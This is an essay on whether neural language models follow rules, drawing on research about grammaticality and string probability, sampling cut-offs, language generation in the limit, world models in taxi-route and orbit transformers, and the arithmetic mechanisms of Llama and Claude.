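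Any probability cut-off above zero permits only finitely many strings, so none can permit every string of the form aⁿbⁿ. This is because the probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most a million strings can have a probability of one in a million or more. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that if there is no limit on the length of grammatical strings, infinitely many of them must be less probable than any given ungrammatical string that the model can produce.

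Language models still rarely write ungrammatical sentences, because the grammatical ones together have nearly all the probability, even though each is very improbable. For example, if there are two grammatical options at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ grammatical strings, or about a million.

We could adjust for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This ranks the correct string (0.5) above the incorrect one (0.07). But it also ranks a 20-token string with 19 even two-way choices and one 1%-likely error (0.41) above a correct string with an even three-way choice at every step (0.33).

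Hu and colleagues tested raw probability and four adjusted scores on English sentences, using GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. They measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. No score exceeded 0.75 on this measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Chomsky had predicted in 1957 that a ranking by probability would have "grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list".

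### A cut-off for each token

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) applies the cut-off to each token instead. Under this definition, a network generates a string if every token in it has a probability of at least c, given the tokens before it. With c = 0.05, the 20-token string passes because each of its tokens has a probability of 0.5, and the two-token string fails because its error has a probability of 0.01. Strings are no longer excluded for being long, so infinitely many can pass. The paper uses this definition to prove that quite small networks can generate nested brackets up to a fixed depth.

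They also noted that one network generates different languages depending on c. At c = 0.005, the string with the error is permitted, and if c is low enough, a softmax network of the kind they studied generates every string. Their constructions have a wide gap between the probabilities of permitted and forbidden brackets, so the choice of c hardly matters. English has no such gap, because a common agreement mistake, such as "are" after "The key to the cabinets", may be far more probable than a rare but correct noun after "The".

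### Cutting off tokens during generation

The software that runs a language model often removes unlikely tokens before it picks one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Other methods keep every token above a fixed probability. The removed tokens cannot be picked, so L(M) no longer contains every string.

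The permitted strings depend on the truncation method. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives examples from GPT-2. After "Donald", the model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 permits only "Trump" and rules out "Donald Duck". After "My name", it permits only "is", although "was" is also correct. A fixed probability cut-off of 0.0003 would permit more continuations there, but it would be too strict after "The", where it could permit at most 3,333 words and top-p sampling permits over ten thousand.

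Hewitt, Manning and Liang offer a reason for thinking that there is a right place to cut. Training penalises a model by −log P for each token that actually comes next, and this penalty grows without limit as P approaches zero. A model therefore hedges by leaving a little probability on everything. They treat its output as a mixture,

P = λP\* + (1 − λ)Q

where P\* is the true distribution of text, Q is a nearly even spread over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Sampling should then permit the tokens to which P\* gives some probability. This is a sensible aim for producing natural text, but it doesn't identify the grammatical strings, because people make mistakes and P\* gives those mistakes some probability too. The mixture is also an idealisation, and nobody can read P\* off the weights.

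Always taking the most likely token removes the need for a cut-off and, apart from ties, gives each prompt exactly one continuation. This works for addition modulo 59, where each question has one right answer, but not for a language such as aⁿbⁿ, because the rule permits infinitely many strings and the model generates at most one from an empty prompt.

The choice of method can make a great difference to how well a system appears to follow a rule. Suppose that correct tokens have 99% of the probability at every step. If the software samples from the model's own probabilities, the chance of getting every step right is

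- 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% for 20 steps
- 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% for 200 steps.

If the most likely token is always a correct one, software that always picks that token gets all 200 steps right on every run, using the same weights.

We could use these percentages to say that a network follows a rule to a degree, namely the total probability it gives to strings that conform, without needing a permitted set or a cut-off. With this measure we could check whether a network mostly conforms to a rule we already have in mind, but we couldn't distinguish that rule from similar ones. A looser rule always scores at least as high as a stricter one, and the rule that permits every finite string scores highest. (Even that score can be below 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) describes a model that could stop at any step but has only about a 70% chance of ever stopping.) Removing a rare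 but correct string from a rule also barely changes its score.

### Comparing matched sentences

Most researchers who test grammar with probabilities compare two sentences that differ in one respect. For example, in a widely used test called BLiMP, a model should assign a higher probability to "Brett knew what many waiters find" than to "Brett knew that many waiters find". *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers and found an average BLiMP score of 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the models tested were small or old, and models trained on more text tended to do better.

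Hu and colleagues explain why such pairs can work when a cut-off fails. In their account, a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to want to convey its message, and on whether they make a mistake in doing so. GPT-2 finds "The moon emerge" more probable than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. If m is the message and ε is the small chance of a mistake, then roughly

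log P(correct sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(incorrect sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

If two sentences have nearly the same message, subtracting one's log probability from the other's removes P(m), the probability of the message, so the difference mostly reflects the mistake. The account also predicts that the probabilities within a pair rise and fall together, which Hu and colleagues confirmed in English and Chinese.

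In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) object that bad grammar is not the only thing that lowers a sentence's probability. They started with sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". Only "water cold" is ungrammatical. In all eight models they tested, semantically odd endings like "cold laptops" lowered the probability more than ungrammatical ones did. In seven of the eight, odd but possible endings like "cold tears" lowered it about as much.

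This is strong evidence against inferring bad grammar from low probability, but it doesn't refute Hu and colleagues, whose account predicts it. Hardly anyone wants to say that John was craving laptops, so that pair doesn't hold the message constant. Comparing probabilities is informative only after someone has chosen sentences that differ in grammar and little else, which requires prior knowledge of the grammar. The comparison also can't show whether a single sentence is grammatical, whereas people can judge one by itself.

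The network's internal activity may still indicate grammaticality better than its output probabilities do. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity, using ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The classifier separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in standard English tests better than string probability did, and its scores correlated only weakly or moderately with probability. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained a similar classifier on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Its average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of 25 models.

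These results are evidence that a language model distinguishes ungrammatical sentences from merely unlikely ones. They don't define a set of permitted outputs, because the classifier's boundary depends on examples that researchers labelled, and the model can still produce a sentence that the classifier labels ungrammatical. With a fixed boundary, Li and Kim's classifier was also generally less accurate than comparing the probabilities of matched sentences.

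### Whether language models are generative grammars

In *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics* (2024), Portelance and Jasbi argue that language models are generative models in Chomsky's original sense. He defined such a model as a device that generates all the grammatical sentences of a language and no others. This definition doesn't require rewrite rules, so a neural network could qualify. Portelance and Jasbi see a trained model as the grammar of a particular language, and the untrained design as a theory of which grammars are learnable.

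Portelance and Jasbi are right that the definition doesn't exclude networks. But a softmax model generates every string, grammatical or not, so it fails the requirement to generate only the sentences of the language if the definition is taken literally. Portelance and Jasbi accept that string probability can't separate ungrammatical strings from unlikely ones. They propose using "derivational likelihood" instead, the probability that a model derives a string given all its weights and internal states. They think this encodes the model's grammatical knowledge, but admit that we don't always have a clear way to extract it. The proposal also has a problem in principle, because the same computation assigns probabilities to both aabb and aab. If only aabb has a derivation, a derivation must be something narrower than that computation, and nobody has said what it is for an ordinary transformer.

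Their argument works better for another kind of network they discuss, which learns probabilities for explicit grammatical rules. Suppose such a network uses S → ab half the time and S → aSb the other half. It gives aⁿbⁿ a probability of (1/2)ⁿ and gives aab a probability of exactly zero, because the rules cannot derive it. This model is probabilistic but still defines a set of permitted strings. Ordinary language models lack such a set because they use softmax and have no explicit grammatical rules, not because they use probabilities.

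### What belongs to the network alone

The repairs differ in what they need besides the weights:

| Property | What it needs besides the weights |
|---|---|
| The probability and rank of each next token | Nothing |
| Total probability of the strings that conform to R | Someone to specify R |
| Higher probability for the correct sentence in each matched pair | Someone to choose the pairs |
| The set of strings, or of tokens at each step, above a cut-off | An observer's cut-off |
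| The set of strings that can come out under top-k or top-p sampling | A sampling method and its setting |
| The single output from always taking the likeliest token | A sampling method |

The first three are facts about the network's own probabilities, though people choose which facts to ask about. None of them is a set of permitted outputs. The sets further down depend on a choice that the weights do not determine.

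A deflationist can respond by changing what S stands for in the schema. A chatbot with fixed settings combines a network with a sampling method, and this larger system has a definite set of strings it can generate. We can describe it without positing a rule-entity. The drawback is that a user who changes p from 0.95 to 0.99 may change which rule the system follows without changing any weights.

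## Producing correct outputs without settling on a rule

A system that produces one definite string at a time avoids the problem of probabilities, but even if every string conforms to some rule, that is not enough to show that the system has picked up the rule. Mathematicians have proved that a learner can keep producing correct new strings forever even when no learner could work out which language the strings belong to.

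### Naming a language and generating from it

The proof concerns a game that Mark Gold described in 1967. The game starts with a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each a set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time. The adversary can use any order and repeat strings, but must eventually show every string in K. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is K. It is never told whether a guess is right, and it never sees a string labelled as outside K. The learner identifies K in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some step onwards, even if it doesn't know when it has reached that step.

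*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an easy case with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. The learner should guess "even length" until a string of odd length appears, and then switch. A learner that began with "all strings" might never correct itself, because no example could contradict that guess.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out when identification is possible. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) mentions the central idea, a finite "tell-tale" set. Every language L on the list must have a finite set of strings T such that no candidate smaller than L contains all of T. (A smaller candidate lacks some of L's strings and contains no others.) Once the learner has seen T, it can guess L without the risk that the target is a smaller language whose strings would never contradict the guess. In the easy case, a single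 odd string is a tell-tale for "all strings". Every finite list meets Angluin's condition, but the list of all regular languages (those that machines with finitely many states can recognise) does not.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan used the same game, except that their learner outputs a string instead of naming a language. The learner generates from K in the limit if, from some step onwards, every output belongs to K and is not among the examples so far. They assume that every candidate is infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new strings. They proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of candidates (one whose members can be numbered L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on), including the lists for which identification is impossible.

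### One missing number

A small example shows how a system can produce correct outputs without settling on a rule. Let the strings be the positive whole numbers. The candidates are "all numbers" and, for each number k, "all numbers except k".

No learner can identify the target in every case. "All numbers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers leaves out some k, and "all numbers except k" is then a smaller candidate that contains the whole set. An adversary can defeat any learner like this:

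1. Hold back 1, and show 2, 3, 4 and so on until the learner guesses "all except 1". If it never does, the target is "all except 1" and the learner has failed.
2. When the learner makes that guess, show 1. Then hold back the smallest number not yet shown, say 6, and show 7, 8, 9 and so on until the learner guesses "all except 6".
3. Show 6, and continue in the same way.

If the learner never gets stuck at any of these stages, every number eventually appears, so the target is "all numbers" and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

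Generating is much easier. The learner only has to output an unseen number other than the smallest unseen one:

- If the target is "all numbers", every output is valid from the start.
- If the target is "all except k", the adversary must eventually show all the numbers below k, and there are only finitely many. From then on, k is the smallest unseen number, because the adversary never shows it. The learner therefore avoids k, and every other unseen number is valid.

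Here is the start of a game in which the target is "all except 3" and the learner always outputs the second smallest unseen number.

| Step | Adversary shows | Smallest unseen | Learner outputs | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Yes |

The learner makes no mistakes after step 3, but it never determines that the number 3 is missing from the target. It would have produced the same outputs if the target had been "all numbers" and the adversary had not yet presented 3.

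In some games, the learner can give a correct output without knowing the rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe one where the target can be any infinite sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers. A learner that has seen 4 and 7 can't tell whether the spacing is 3 or 1, but 10 belongs to the sequence either way. When the target is every whole number except one, no choice is safe because any unseen number might be the missing one, and no fixed number of examples guarantees a valid output.

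### How the general proof works

A learner can fail if it always generates from the first language on the list that contains all the examples so far. K is somewhere on the list, but the learner never reaches it if a larger language containing K comes first. With "all numbers" at the top of the list, the learner would stay there forever and might output the missing number at every step.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's solution uses what they call critical languages. A language is consistent at a given step if it contains every example so far. It is critical if it is consistent and is also a subset of every consistent language that comes before it on the list. The proof has three parts:

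1. K eventually becomes critical and stays critical. Only finitely many languages come before K. Any of them that doesn't contain all of K lacks some string in K, and the adversary must eventually show that string, which rules the language out. After that, every consistent language before K contains K.
2. If two languages are critical at the same step, the later one is a subset of the earlier one. This follows from the definition.
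3. At step t, the learner considers the first t languages, takes the last critical one, and outputs its first unseen string. Once t is large enough to include K and K has become critical, the last critical language is either K or a later one, which must be a subset of K. The output is valid in both cases.

Suppose the list in the number game begins with "all numbers", then "all except 1", "all except 2" and so on. The critical languages are always "all numbers" and "all except k", where k is the smallest unseen number. If the learner can consider the whole list, it takes "all except k" and outputs the second smallest unseen number, as in the table.

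The learner can't determine which of the critical languages is K, and it may never stop changing which language it uses. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that a computer can run a version of this procedure if it can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate language. The computer compares larger and larger finite portions of the candidates, so it never has to compare two infinite sets.

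### Which rule to ascribe to the generator

Kripke's sceptic relied on the fact that past use is finite. In the number game, even an endless run of valid outputs wouldn't show that the learner had settled on the target. Valid outputs always fit looser rules as well, since every number in "all except 3" is also in "all numbers".

The learner does follow a rule, namely "output the second smallest unseen number", and a deflationist should ascribe this rule first. It holds at every step and explains both the valid outputs and the two mistakes in the table. In the deflationary schema, the property P is then a relation between the examples and the output. "Produce numbers other than 3", by contrast, is true of the outputs only from step 4, and only because of what the adversary happened to show. In Quine's terms, the outputs come to fit the target's rule, but the learner's own procedure produces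 them.

Valid outputs don't show which procedure produced them either. Another learner could output any unseen number larger than the count of different numbers it has seen. If the missing number is k, this learner makes no mistakes after k different examples, whatever order they come in. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) showed that every countable list has a generator for which the number of different examples needed before it stops making mistakes depends on the target but not on the order. The two learners end up equally reliable, although they follow different rules.

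The theorem proves only what is possible, so it doesn't show that any actual language model has failed to settle on a rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner also receives examples forever, whereas a model with frozen weights is more like that learner at a single step, when the learner is using one definite language from the list. Real models also use how often different strings occur, which plays no role in the game.

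### The price of covering the whole language

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that generation in the limit allows a generator to leave out strings of the target. A generator of English could succeed by producing only "very nice", "very very nice" and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own procedure may draw on thinner and thinner parts of K. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a trained model produces only a narrow range of outputs, and the learner's early mistakes to hallucination.

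Requiring the learner to cover the whole language brings back much of the difficulty of identification. Suppose the learner in the number game must output a set of numbers at each step. It can choose "all except the smallest unseen number", which eventually lies within the target and omits at most one member. If it may not omit any, it has to output the target itself, which we know is impossible. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved a strong negative result for a precise version of this requirement, called exhaustive generation. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2025), in *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation*, note that many natural breadth requirements make generation almost as hard as identification.

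Partial coverage can be much easier, depending on how one measures it. One measure is the share of the target's first n strings, ordered perhaps from most to least common, that the generator ever produces as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, explain that this share can fall to zero for the 2024 procedure, but that a different procedure guarantees at least half for every countable list. A generator with a high share can still leave large gaps. For example, if it produced every number except 8 to 11, 16 to 20, 32 to 37 and so on, its share would approach 100% even as the gaps grew longer. Kleinberg and Wei proved that, for some lists, every generator that becomes valid must miss almost all the strings in arbitrarily large regions of the target.

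Limits on memory affect the tasks differently. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that remember nothing and respond only to the latest example. They output an infinite set at each step, and the adversary may show each string only finitely many times. Generation is then still possible for every countable list. In the number game, the generator could always output "every number above the one just shown", which is valid once the numbers below the missing one have stopped appearing. Such a generator keeps no record of the examples, so nothing in it could correspond to the target.

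Limiting memory reduces coverage more. For a list of five languages, the best general guarantee without memory is that the generator's sets will repeatedly cover at least a sixth of the target language. Remembering the last few examples doesn't improve this guarantee, but storing one well-chosen example raises it to a third. A learner that remembers only its last guess can fail to identify the target exactly, even with only three languages on the list.

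Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, found a similar pattern for regular languages that machines with at most s states can recognise. With modest memory, a learner can settle on a language that lies within the target and omits only strings of up to 2s − 2 symbols (18 symbols for ten states). There can be exponentially many such strings, and any learner with much less than exponential memory must omit exponentially many. With exponential memory, the learner can identify the target exactly.

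Even producing valid output without identifying the rule may take an infeasible number of examples. If several candidate languages have exactly 500 strings in common, an adversary can present those 500 first, and then no new string is certain to belong to the target. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, used this idea to calculate how many examples guarantee success for a finite list of candidates, whatever the target and the order of the examples. For three regular languages over two symbols, each with a ten-state machine, their general upper bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and they proved that some lists need numbers that grow about this fast. For context-free languages, the class that includes aⁿbⁿ, no program can calculate a sufficient number from the grammars, even for only two candidates. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation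 in the Limit*, found a much smaller bound for machines that never return to a state after leaving it. With the same sizes, it is 2²⁸, or about 268 million.

These are worst cases, and ordinary text isn't chosen by an adversary. But they mean that the 2024 theorem alone can't explain how language models learn from a feasible amount of text. The results on breadth also suggest that, in testing, what a system leaves out can be better evidence about its rule than its error rate.

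### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Experiments can test whether trained networks produce valid outputs without having learned the rule behind them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. They mapped Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links and generated routes between the points. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

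All three networks nearly always predicted a legal next turn. When the first network planned journeys it had not seen in training, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But next-turn accuracy can be a very weak test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs deep, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

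Their own test looks further ahead. The state of a journey consists of the current intersection and the destination. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are legal, however different the earlier turns were. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after one history but not after the other. This is the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about machines with finitely many states. The test has two parts:

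- *Compression* measures whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state.
- *Distinction* measures how many of the continuations that separate two different states the network recognises as separating them.

Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%, so the scores (1 is perfect) depend partly on this cut-off.

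| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

They also tried to reconstruct a street map from the random-walk network's routes. The result included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map.

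Detours caused further problems. At each turn, the software had some chance of replacing the network's choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a random detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

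When the software instead chose the legal turn that the network had ranked lowest, the random-walk network's result at 75% fell to 51.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were far from recovering the street map. For the random-walk network, evidence from its internal activity has since overturned much of this conclusion. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that they could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity, and were right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They also replaced the signal for the current intersection with the signal for another one near the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the turn that would have been correct from the new position, which it never did without the edit.

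Most of the network's trouble was in keeping track of its position. The signals for thousands of intersections overlap. Late in a journey, when the destination is still far away, the correct signal weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can outweigh it. The network then makes a turn that may be legal at the wrong intersection but not where the taxi is. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories from the compression test and found the correct shared intersection in the network's activity every time, even though the network failed the test on 94 of the pairs. Strengthening the correct signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

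Therefore, neither a network's legal turns nor the incoherence of the map implied by its outputs showed whether it had a map. The original conclusion holds up better for the network trained on shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of the intersections. Their findings also make other low scores harder to interpret. For instance, GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle that Vafa and colleagues gave it but scored only 0.21 on compression. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

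### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of a shared state to physics. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match. In Newton's mechanics, planets' next positions depend on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network had learned to use this state, it should have treated similar states alike when it learned a new task from a few examples. Instead, it often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for different ones.

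They then trained the network further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including these two:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

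A comparison model that received the true state gave Newton's law every time.

This is good evidence that the network had no accurate force calculation ready to use. It is weaker evidence about how the network predicted orbits, because the further training changed its weights and the strange formulas describe its performance on the new task. Predicting an orbit also doesn't require calculating forces. Newton's law implies that a planet moves in an ellipse around its sun, as Kepler had already found, so a network could fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue the curve.

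Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence of this in transformers trained on simpler orbits. When a network could use 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). The networks that used more positions made better long-range predictions.

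Liu and colleagues conclude that the first kind of network is Keplerian and the second Newtonian. But they read these quantities from the networks' activity without testing whether changing them would change the predictions, so a network might contain the ellipse's dimensions without using them. "Continue the ellipse" is therefore a plausible hypothesis about how the first kind of network works, while Newton's law is so far only a rule that fits its outputs.

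## Many partial regularities in place of one rule

The networks that predicted orbits may each have used a single method, even if it wasn't Newton's. Other networks seem to get their answers from many narrow regularities at once, and no short rule describes how they work. The best-studied examples are language models doing arithmetic.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether language models do arithmetic by a general procedure or by remembering answers. They gave prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to four models with no special training in arithmetic, focusing on Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it receives 226 as one unit rather than three digits.

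To find the important components, the researchers copied activity from the model's run on another problem, such as 21 + 17, into its run on 226 − 68, one component at a time. They then checked whether the original answer, 158, became less probable or the other problem's answer, 38, became more probable. A few attention mechanisms carried the numbers and the operation sign to the end of the prompt, where feedforward modules in the second half of the network produced the answer. When the researchers held every other component at its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

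Nikankin and colleagues then examined the neurons, the individual units of those modules. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get the sums right. Most of them responded to a simple pattern:

| Type of pattern | Example of when a neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
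| Digits | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

They counted a neuron as matching a pattern if the pattern covered at least 60% of the sums that activated the neuron most. By this standard, they could classify 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

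Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, and others boost answers that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get both boosts. A neuron that boosts answers from 140 to 165 would then put 158 ahead, although no neuron has subtracted 68 from 226.

Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the sums it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other sums. The model still got most of the covered sums right because other neurons also favoured the correct answers. Switching off neurons for several of the patterns that one sum fits lowered accuracy much further. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

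Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or pure memorisation. The experiments are good evidence that these neurons cause the answers, but weaker evidence that there is no algorithm, because the researchers chose the patterns by eye and classified the neurons one at a time. An orderly method that used many neurons together could look like a bag of heuristics when examined this way.

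### The same neurons for sums and months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found more order in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the main model in the earlier study. They asked it questions such as what month comes six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 to February, although it represents the months as points on a circle and might have found the answer by moving six places around.

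The evidence came from copying activity between prompts. Activity from "6 + 8 =" could make the model answer "February" to a question about other months. Conversely, activity from the question about August could make it answer 14, or sometimes 114, to an unrelated sum. The model often got questions with large numbers wrong, such as the one about twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from such questions into a sum, the model still gave the correct total (30 for the October question) 63% of the time. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

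Much of the adding depended on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's feedforward module. Without them, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. With only these neurons left in the module, it was 86%. Neurons from the same small set also did the adding for months, weekdays and hours. They form groups, each of which finds the remainder when the total is divided by a particular number. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account by the company that took part in the research, gives these steps for 6 + 8:

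- Modulo 2: 0 + 0 = 0
- Modulo 5: 1 + 3 = 4
- Modulo 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

Other groups work modulo 20, 50 and 100, and the remainders together identify 14. A neuron that responds to even totals is part of a systematic method here, though it looks like an isolated heuristic when examined alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark also propose a single algorithm in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they think the models add by manipulating it.

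These findings don't refute the bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues accepted that models use remainders of this kind but thought they were only part of the mechanism, and about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, in one model. To change the model's answers through the remainders alone, they had to make the signals ten times stronger than normal, so other signals probably matter too. They also did not trace how the model converts 14 to February. Still, the 28 neurons are a good candidate for a tacit rule because they all contribute to sums about numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

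### How Claude added 36 and 59

Another model combines a rough method with an exact one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, with signals for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a signal for "about 92". Another path finds the last digit, with signals for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to "ends in 5", much as if the model were looking up 6 + 9 in a memorised table. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

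The estimate can be wrong by up to 4 and the answer will still be correct. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, so the answer would have been wrong by ten.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They also traced the model's answer in this conversation and found the same two paths. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without them.

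Claude could state the rule for carrying, and its answer fit that rule, but the rule apparently did not guide Claude, since it does not seem to have helped cause the answer. The case would be different if Claude had written out the carrying first, because it would then have computed the answer partly from those written steps.

According to Anthropic, the method that revealed the two paths captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it finds may be a product of the tools. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explains that the diagrams come from a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components replace the feedforward modules.

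An intervention on a different task supports the last-digit path. The signal for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the model has to add 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this signal with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The same component therefore contributes to sums in very different contexts.

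### When a description earns its place

We now have several descriptions of a network that adds, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern helps us decide which to accept. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list and predicts them well enough to be useful, even if it has exceptions.

There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A table of the answers, with 8 bits for each, takes 80,000 bits. "Add the two numbers" has 19 characters, or 152 bits at 8 bits per character. Suppose that a network gets 500 of the sums wrong. For each error, we need 14 bits to identify the sum and 8 bits to record the network's answer:

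152 + 500 × (14 + 8) = 11,152 bits

The rule and its exceptions together are therefore about a seventh as long as the table. The rule would stop saving space only if the network got more than about 3,600 sums wrong.

A description of the heuristics is longer than the rule, but it may also predict the errors, which someone using the rule would have to list separately without explaining them. The table compares what each description predicts. Its heuristics are a simplified version of Claude's two paths.

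| Description | For a new sum, 136 + 259 | For errors |
|---|---|---|
| Table of 10,000 answers | Nothing | Nothing beyond the errors it lists |
| "Add the two numbers" | 395 | There won't be any |
| Rough estimate plus last digit | An answer ending in 5, and 395 if the estimate is close enough | Wrong answers will tend to be off by a multiple of ten |

Heuristics can also be used to predict which sums will be hard. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that language models use only the next column of digits to determine whether to carry. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the first digit of 147 + 255 before the others. The hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units carry. With two numbers and random digits, a column adds up to exactly 9 only one time in ten. With three numbers,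 the carry from the column below can be 0, 1 or 2, so the next column is not enough to determine the carry one time in five. The heuristic should therefore do fairly well with two numbers and worse with more, which is what Baeumel and colleagues found.

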